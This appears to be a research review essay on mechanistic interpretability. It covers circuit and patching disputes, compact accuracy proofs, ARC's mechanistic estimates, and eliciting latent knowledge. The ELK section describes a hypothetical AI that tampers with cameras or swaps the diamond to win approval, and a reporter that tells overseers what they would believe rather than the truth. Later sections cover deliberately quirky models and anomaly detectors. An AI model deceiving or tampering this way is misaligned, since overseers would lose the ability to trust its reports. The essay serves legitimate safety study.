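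Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard the search there as failed because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers, while they often get scores around 85% elsewhere. Narrowing the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong names can also mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap has closed but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three such components together would change the answer.

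The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, which tested factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions that make GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction that works for one pair may only make the model give the other run's answer, which wouldn't explain how the model recalls facts.

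When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. So both groups agree on where GPT-2 mainly stores the position, but they disagree about whether a path that only an edit activates is an illusion or a real but unused part of the network's structure. An unused path doesn't help predict what an unedited model will do unless some new input also activates it.

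### Several correct explanations of one network

More than one explanation can match a network perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. Both strategies produced many valid answers: several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the intervention tests. The number grew dramatically with the size of the network.

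A network with two neurons is enough to see how this happens. Suppose it takes inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its neurons compute

h₁ = a + b, and h₂ = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0,

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. One explanation is that the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. Another is that it computes "at least one" as h₁ − h₂ and "both" as h₂, then subtracts the second from the first. Swapping any of these variables, while holding the explanation's other variable fixed, always has the effect that the explanation predicts. The two explanations describe the same arithmetic in different coordinates, so no such experiment can show whether the network "really" counts.

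This ambiguity matters if the explanations only agree on familiar inputs, as counting and nesting do for brackets.

### Two solutions to a labelling challenge

In 2023, Stephen Casper published a small transformer and challenged others to work out the program that generated its training labels. The inputs are pairs of whole numbers (X, Y) from 0 to 112, which form a grid of 12,769 points. The program labels each point true or false. The boundaries between the two regions are the line X + Y = 133 and two curves, one of which is X² = 200√Y. Training used only about half of the points.

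In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) concluded that nobody could recover the program from the network because the network had never learned it. In their view, the network labels a point by interpolating between nearby points. Casper accepted this as a solution but qualified his acceptance because they had not found the program.

Another researcher then looked at the same network and found what seemed to be a coherent algorithm. If true points are red and false ones blue, each row of the grid (each value of X) has at most two colour changes. Row 30, for example, is blue up to a cut-off between 20 and 21, and red after that. The researcher found neurons that each make a simple contribution to a row:

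- red across the whole row
- blue from the left edge
- blue from the right edge
- red from the right edge

These contributions add up to the pattern for a row. For instance, a weak red across the whole row plus a stronger blue at both ends gives blue, red, then blue. The researcher kept one neuron of each type and set the other 1,020 neurons and the residual stream to zero. The four remaining neurons reproduced 98.7% of the network's labels.

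This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how the network finds the cut-offs. The four neurons kept their original activations, which already contain the results of earlier computation. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons are nearly enough to produce the label, but not that the network calculates their activations from a rule about rows. The researcher acknowledged that the network might use row colouring and still find the cut-offs by interpolation, in which case both solutions would be partly right.

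The network's mistakes cluster near the curved boundaries. It makes none on rows of a single colour and tends to make the most on rows with two colour changes. A linear probe read X from the activations after the attention layer with 100% accuracy, but Y with only 78%. This suggests that the network represents the row accurately but the position within the row less precisely, so it puts some cut-offs in the wrong place.

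That would explain mistakes near boundaries, but not why they occur mainly at the curved ones. Interpolation by copying the label of the nearest training point has a similar problem, because it should cause mistakes along the straight line too. A network that extends nearby edges in straight lines would do well on the line and badly on the curves, but this is a more specific hypothesis than interpolation in general.

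Two further experiments could help settle the question. One is to replace the four neurons' activations with values calculated from the proposed row rules and check whether the result reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its correct labels. If the 98.7% covers the whole grid, about 166 points remain unexplained, and those could include many of the mistakes. The other is to retrain the network with a different half of the points held out. Its mistakes should move to where training points are now missing if it interpolates between neighbours, but stay near the same cut-offs if they come from an imprecise Y.

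The researcher also set a transformer's weights by hand so that it coloured rows and labelled every point correctly. This shows that a transformer can work that way, but not that Casper's does. Standard tests may not show which explanation is right either. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent, and check whether the output stays the same. The researcher pointed out that if row colouring is right and the first solution is wrong, causal scrubbing apparently failed to expose a wrong explanation.

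### Is a circuit about its task?

Researchers usually accept a circuit if removing it damages performance and keeping only the circuit preserves performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) add two requirements. Different examples of a task should use much the same parts (consistency), and removing the circuit should damage its own task more than others (specificity).

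They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic, the name sentences and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching each part of the model and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers, and once with individual MLP neurons.

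| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger components form consistent circuits that reveal little about the particular task, while the neurons are specific to a task but differ from example to example. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, which may do general work that every task needs. Addition was a partial exception, since components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

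The circuits found also depended heavily on the choice of method. With attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

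### Rare words and common words

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixed control. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits, each a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers.

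Circuits looked different whether they came from different bands or the same one. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits from two runs on the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for different bands.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. The average improvement on other conditions was 81 to 97% of the improvement on the band the added connections came from, which suggests that the connections found only for rare words do little that is specific to rare words. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

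Interchangeable circuits can still differ in accuracy on some inputs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on the two bands of more common words got 71.7% of the rarer words right, while the full model got at least 92.9% in every band. Circuits found on the rarer bands were larger and scored 92.1% on common words. As with the simplified bracket models, someone who found the circuit on easier inputs would underestimate how well the model does on harder ones. This asymmetry mostly reversed in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, so it doesn't hold in general.

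The way researchers test a circuit can make it seem more accurate than it is. Many keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### A label that fits 42% of the time

Explanations usually end up as short descriptions, such as "this head attends to the previous token", which later researchers treat as established. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an AI agent to analyse circuits, compared its descriptions with those in six published studies, and found that some of the disagreements came from the studies.

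One study had described a head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The head gave its highest attention to the previous token in only 42% of them. The original description came from the name task, and a head can behave differently in other text. A reader who sees only the label wouldn't know that it was based on that task.

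The agent's agreement with a published study isn't reliable confirmation either, because Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads in GPT-2's name circuit and their functions from memory.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that doesn't use published descriptions. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used this to score how well each study had grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five tasks, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups reflect some real similarity between heads, but many of their heads aren't close substitutes for each other.

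### Checks that reduce these errors

Researchers can check an explanation against a model without knowing the right answers, by running both on the same inputs and looking for cases where they differ. The explanation has to be specific enough to run. Researchers should also include inputs unlike those they used to build it, and check whether it reproduces the model's mistakes. For a single attention head, the equivalent is to report how often the description of the head holds and on what kind of text.

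Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream for directions to swap along, because everything earlier layers pass on at a position goes through that stream. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting the direction to many examples and testing it on others. Repeating the search with random weights in the layer would show how easily it succeeds when there is nothing to find.

Circuits need different controls. Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits or randomly chosen components of the same number and type. Makou and colleagues repeat the circuit search and keep the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They also test each circuit on every kind of input, keeping only the selected connections.

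A search may miss a difference between mechanisms because it is not sensitive enough. To test for this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure that had found no real difference between rare and common words detected this difference.

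## How complete must an explanation be to rule a heuristic out?

Finding the intended circuit in a network doesn't show that nothing else affects the output. In the chess network, for example, the look-ahead mechanism shows the same signs of working even on puzzles where a preference for safe moves produces the wrong answer. To rule out such a heuristic, researchers need an account of everything that can change the output, and a way to tell whether the account is complete. They have tried proving a minimum accuracy, deducing the accuracy from the weights, and comparing every step of an explanation with the network.

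### Proving a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and on average they get 99.92% of all possible inputs right. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. Given 3, 50, 17 and 20, it attends almost entirely to 50. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head make little difference.

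To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a percentage from a network's weights, and gave a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy can't be below that percentage. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the value that would lower accuracy most, a method they call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation doesn't test the worst case, so it can miss a heuristic that matters on only a few inputs.

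The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on (3, 50, 3, 20), (17, 50, 17, 20) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on (3, 50, 17, 20), so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

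| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of the network both depend on the largest number. The cruder proof finds the worst case for each part separately, so the largest number may be 50 for one part and 12 for the other, which is impossible for a real input. The better proof reduces this problem by first separating out the portion of the effect that depends only on the largest number.

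A guarantee also limits where failures can be. The second proof certifies 95.3% of inputs as correct, so the whole disagreement set must lie in the other 4.7%, or about 790,000 inputs. The networks actually fail on about 13,000. No heuristic, known or unknown, can cause a failure on a certified input. Running the networks on every input gives the strongest guarantee without explaining anything, so researchers need an explanation to rule out a proxy only when there are too many inputs to check.

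Researchers can also use the proofs to grade explanations. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same length generally gave higher guarantees for networks whose attention scores follow the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by any method.

The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with a simple approximation. The errors in the approximations were small and mostly didn't build up. But they couldn't explain why, so their proof had to allow for the worst combination of errors, and it guaranteed almost nothing. For example, 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short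 explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers. As one way forward, they suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on mechanistic estimates, which deduce what a network does from its structure instead of generalising from sampled inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network for which a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of 0. The network then outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Sampling would suggest that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would change only for those 100 inputs until someone found a reason in the weights to expect 1 on other inputs too.

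ARC judges these estimates partly by their mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true value) for a given amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, estimating it from N random inputs gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, that lets an algorithm achieve an error at least as low as sampling does with the same computation. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

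The other measure, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. The total includes every check in the explanation and whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given that explanation. An unexplained heuristic that makes the network more accurate would therefore add to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

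ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such methods. The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update their neurons h by

h ← ReLU(W·h + w·x),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a final matrix converts h into a logit for each position.

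### Ten parameters, then 32, then 432

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, a and then b, so the second-largest is the smaller one. In an ideal version that ARC built by hand, every weight is 1 or −1. The neurons end up holding ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), and the final matrix turns them into logits of b − a for the first position and a − b for the second, so this version always picks the position of the smaller number.

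The trained network is slightly off. The difference between its logits is p·a − q·b, where p and q are positive and change from one region of the plane to another. In the regions next to the line a = b, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer when b is about 1.0005 times a, or the reverse, instead of exactly when they are equal. This tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian at each end. The inputs come from a bell curve centred on zero, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

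(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to ARC's estimate. The estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also locates the disagreement set, the pairs that differ by less than about 0.05%. On these pairs, the network would be wrong about half the time.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
| --- | --- |
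| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Whether p or q is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That p and q agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 bits |

The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training used, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. But nobody measured that amount, and the only firm limit on it is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits. Whether the explanation counts as "full understanding" is therefore partly a judgement.

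The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one by one would count too many coincidences, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. ARC also used the analysis to build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

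The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Four of them behave as follows when the list begins with 2, 9, 4:

| Number read | Neuron 2: earlier maximum | Neuron 4: increase in the maximum | Neuron 7: maximum minus the latest number | Neuron 6: the same, leaving out the previous number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
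| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is positive, so 4 isn't the largest number so far. Neuron 6 is zero, so 4 would be the largest if the 9 weren't there. Together they show that 4 is the second-largest. If the list had started with 5 instead of 2, neuron 6 would have been 1. ARC calls quantities like the one in neuron 6 leave-one-out maxima. Neuron 1 computes another, which leaves out the number two places before the latest.

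ARC built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the 11 to neurons in its own version. ARC also hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations. It can't yet estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can, and says doing so would be a major breakthrough.

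Readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One found that four neurons closely follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Martin Keane got further, finding that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. The activations follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the final matrix converts the position on the spiral into a position in the list.

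Keane also found that the set of active neurons follows a stable pattern after a large input. He could therefore replace the rest of the computation with a single matrix for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. His formula uses only those two numbers. When he set the other eight to zero, the network was right every time, so its mistakes must depend on those eight. The formula describes how the network succeeds but can't yet predict the 4.7% of lists on which the network fails. The missing step, requested in a reply to his earlier analysis, is a mechanistic estimate that deduces correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

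### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's main practical interest is failures that testing would almost never reveal. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The calculation of carry failures used structure in a similar way.

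The estimate holds only if the three conditions really are independent. If one unusual input can trigger all three, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the explanation behind it, because an unnoticed heuristic could easily link the conditions in this way.

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, reports that methods using the models' internals did better than plain sampling. But the best methods used importance sampling, which runs the model mostly on inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that choice. ARC has since turned to simpler networks with random weights.

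*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that describes the activations in each layer by their averages, variances and higher-order correlations. It calculates these statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N to within 30%, using about as much computation as N samples.

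The method relies on the weights being random. Training can create specific correlations that the method doesn't track, and a learned heuristic would consist of such correlations. ARC hopes to solve this by updating an explanation at every training step. It could then train networks on the estimates, so that a rare but serious failure would influence training even if it never occurred in the data.

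*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that squared error can also be misleading for rare events. If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, always guessing zero gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability from 1,000 random inputs gives an average squared error of 10⁻¹², a million times larger, though neither method reveals anything about the event. Relative error, which ARC used for its result on rare events, avoids this problem because a guess of zero is always 100% off.

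Doing better than sampling doesn't prove understanding either. In 2026, ARC set up a contest to improve on its method. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline. It ran every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, which didn't depend on the weights.

### Checking every step of a logic solver

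Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose conditions, which they call axioms, that an explanation should meet at every step. Their main example is a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a certain kind of formula true. An example is

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂).

Each formula had ten such brackets, called clauses, and up to five variables, so it had at most 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments of values. The transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

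The transformer's first layer collects the two parts of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons matter. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments make true, and strong activity in any one of them is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". The transformer therefore appears to try all 32 assignments. This gives the right answer with five variables, but efficient methods for 2-SAT avoid it because the number of assignments doubles with every extra variable.

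To compare this explanation with the network, Palumbo and colleagues wrote one function that translates activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another that translates symbols back into activations. They then made four checks for each step:

1. Run the explanation from the start up to this step, and compare the result with the symbols read from the network.
2. Run only this step of the explanation, starting from symbols read from the network, and compare again.
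3. Run the explanation from the start up to this step, write the result into the network, and see whether the final answer changes.
4. Do the same, but replace only this step.

For each check, Palumbo and colleagues report ε, an upper limit on the share of formulas that fail it, with 95% confidence. They tried two descriptions of the neurons. One lists the assignments to which each neuron responds, and the other uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that make a neuron less active. These are the results of checks 1 and 3:

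| Step | Symbols differ (check 1) | Final answer changes (check 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, described by lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, described by trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The lists are worse at predicting which neurons are active but better at predicting the answer. This is because the published lists together include all 32 assignments, and an explanation that answers "satisfiable" whenever any of the 32 works is the intended rule. Its answer differs from the network's only when the network is wrong, so the 0.3% is essentially the network's own error rate. The lists would get this score for any equally accurate network, whatever its mechanism, and they can't predict any of its mistakes.

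The trees have the opposite problem. None of them responds positively to the assignment in which only x₀ and x₂ are true, or to the one in which only x₃ is false. If the trees were right, the network would wrongly reject many formulas whose only satisfying assignment is one of these two. But the trees disagree with the network far more often than the network is wrong, so most of these predicted failures can't be real. Someone relying on the trees would report a proxy that the network doesn't have.

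Check 3 also depends on an adjustment. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when writing them back into the network. Without this boost, the final answer changed on 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees. In the real network, an answer may require several moderately active neurons to add up, and the explanation leaves this out.

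Checking an explanation from the start reveals errors that accumulate across steps. When the researchers replaced 1% of the clauses in the explanation with random ones, checks 2 and 4 gave the same results as before for the later steps. But the explanation's final answer, computed with the trees, differed from the network's on 3.2% of formulas, up from 1.3%. If each step can fail on 1% of inputs, the separate checks guarantee nothing about an explanation with 100 steps.

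Even all four checks together can miss a wrong explanation of one part of the network if another part acts as its backup. Palumbo and colleagues suggest replacing parts in every possible combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, and they have no efficient way to do it. The checks here also use about 80,000 random formulas, and even a perfect result on that many would not rule out a heuristic that fails on one formula in 30,000.

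### Can any of this work for large models?

One objection is that these networks are tiny. Llama3-8B has about 18 million times as many parameters as the network that ARC couldn't fully explain, and the proofs that take shortcuts lose most of their strength even on a single attention layer. Researchers with more pragmatic aims can argue that partly understanding a model people use is worth more than fully understanding one that finds the second-largest number.

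ARC replies that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand these small networks. A partial explanation can also leave out the very failures that matter most. One that reproduces 99.9% of a model's answers could miss the three-pair carry rule entirely, because that rule gets only 0.05% of digits wrong.

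This reply is right about what partial accounts can't do, but it doesn't show that complete ones are possible. ARC hopes people won't need to read them. One algorithm would build the explanation during training, using no more compute than the training itself, and another would use it to make estimates. So far, ARC reports only partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

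For large models, researchers can use a partial account to find a heuristic much more easily than to rule one out, as with the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Narrower claims are sometimes easier to establish. For instance, in the networks that find the largest of four numbers, researchers can calculate from the weights the greatest effect that the path around the attention head could have for any last number. In a deeper network, later layers could amplify even a small effect, so researchers would again have to explain why it doesn't grow.

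Proofs and estimates of accuracy also require someone to write down the intended rule. This is easy for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most tasks people give language models.

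## What if people cannot tell the right answer from the proxy?

When nobody can write down the intended rule, designers usually train a model on people's judgements, which are mostly right in simple situations. "Give the answer a person would give" is then a proxy for "give the right answer", and the disagreement set consists of the situations that people misjudge. A researcher who came across one of these situations couldn't use it as a test the way they can use `)(`, because they wouldn't know which answer was right.

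### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and mechanisms that people can't follow the more complicated plans. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest. These actions may keep the diamond safe, but they may also replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

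The footage looks the same either way. But to predict it accurately, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so its activations should contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They imagine giving the predictor a second output, the reporter, which reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on these scenarios:

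- The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The translator answers from the predictor's internal state, while the simulator answers as a person would after seeing the footage and actions. People also supply the training labels, so the simulator's answers match them. In the training scenarios the translator gives the same answers, so both have the same loss. When the system later finds a way of tampering that people can't detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

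Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people misjudge 1% of 10,000 training scenarios in a predictable way. The simulator reproduces their mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator answers correctly and is marked wrong on 100 scenarios, so training favours the simulator.

Better labels help only up to a point. A person who operates the vault and deliberately tries to fool others knows what happened, so they can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. AI assistants could help people label cases that no one would understand unaided. But a reporter can simulate a well-informed person with assistants just as it can simulate an ordinary observer, and it will still be wrong wherever the predictor has learned something that even this person doesn't understand.

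### Can training penalise the human simulator?

Since the labels can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a structural difference that training could penalise. They treated the search as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject a method, because they want a method that succeeds regardless of how the predictor works internally. The counterexamples are hypothetical, so a rejected method might still work on many real networks.

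One proposal is to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to locate a few concepts. But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, and the simulator doesn't. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or physical fields, specifying how to find "diamond" in that representation may take a longer description than specifying how a person reasons.

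Penalising computation has a similar problem. The translator has an advantage because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to do a person's reasoning from scratch. But that reasoning may take a roughly fixed amount of computation, and in a large enough predictor the translator may have to look up so many variables that it is slower than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because hard enough training questions might make simulation slower than translation. They leave the question open.

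Another idea is to penalise a reporter for reading activations from late in the computation, because the predictor computes the footage last and the simulator can't start without it. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe would be faster than an honest one, and would miss any theft.

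Researchers could also require the reporter's answers to be consistent. In two nearly identical situations, tampering may be obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator would report it only in the first, and people comparing the answers might notice. However, a reporter could pass this check by also simulating the comparison and giving whichever answers would look consistent. This takes extra computation, so a consistency check might work if combined with a penalty on computation. Christiano and colleagues consider their argument against this approach "very far from watertight".

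A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this too. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers would then vary a lot without being any more accurate.

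*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses ELK by training a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to act as if the evaluator were ideal. But none of the training examples come from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It could end up reporting the truth, or what an unusually careful person who can still be fooled would believe.

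In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

Researchers can test ELK methods on models they have trained to give wrong answers, because they know the right ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 such models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a specific wrong rule if it contains Bob. For addition, the Bob rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 45 + 32 = 87 and rejects 45 + 32 = 77. For whether a city is the capital of its region, the Bob rule is to answer yes if it is the largest city there, which is a fairly good proxy.

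Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on questions with Alice's name and tested them on questions with Bob's. The training data are ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's, because the model gives the right answer when a question has Alice's name. A probe could therefore learn to read either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give.

Probes in the middle layers mostly continued to give the right answer for Bob, while some in later layers followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing on Alice's questions came within 5% of its best. This choice doesn't require any labels for Bob.

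The measure of success is the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three terms are AUC-ROC values for telling true answers from false ones. The floor comes from a probe that follows Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method compares the activations for the same question with each of the two possible answers attached, and it recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

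These are good results for a simple method, and they show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But Alice's answers are both correct and what a knowledgeable person would say, so a probe for "what an expert would answer" would do just as well as a probe for the truth. The experiment rules out a reporter that repeats the model's output but can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

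The results may also depend on how the researchers trained the models. They used LoRA, a method that changed the weights only slightly. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76% (leaving out the largest model).

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, ran a different test with a known answer. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, then recovered the word both from the model's internals and from its behaviour alone.

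### Flagging unusual mechanisms

A method could also be useful if it only flagged answers that people shouldn't trust. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor predicts the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect that the reason is different, without anyone having to interpret it.

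Mallen and colleagues tried a basic version. For each question, they made a list x of the outputs of the probes at every layer. They calculated the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists over Alice's easy questions, and scored new questions by

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which is large if the layers' outputs form an unusual combination. The detector had no examples of Bob when they fitted it. It then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC-ROC of up to 0.95, and almost perfectly on most of the datasets.

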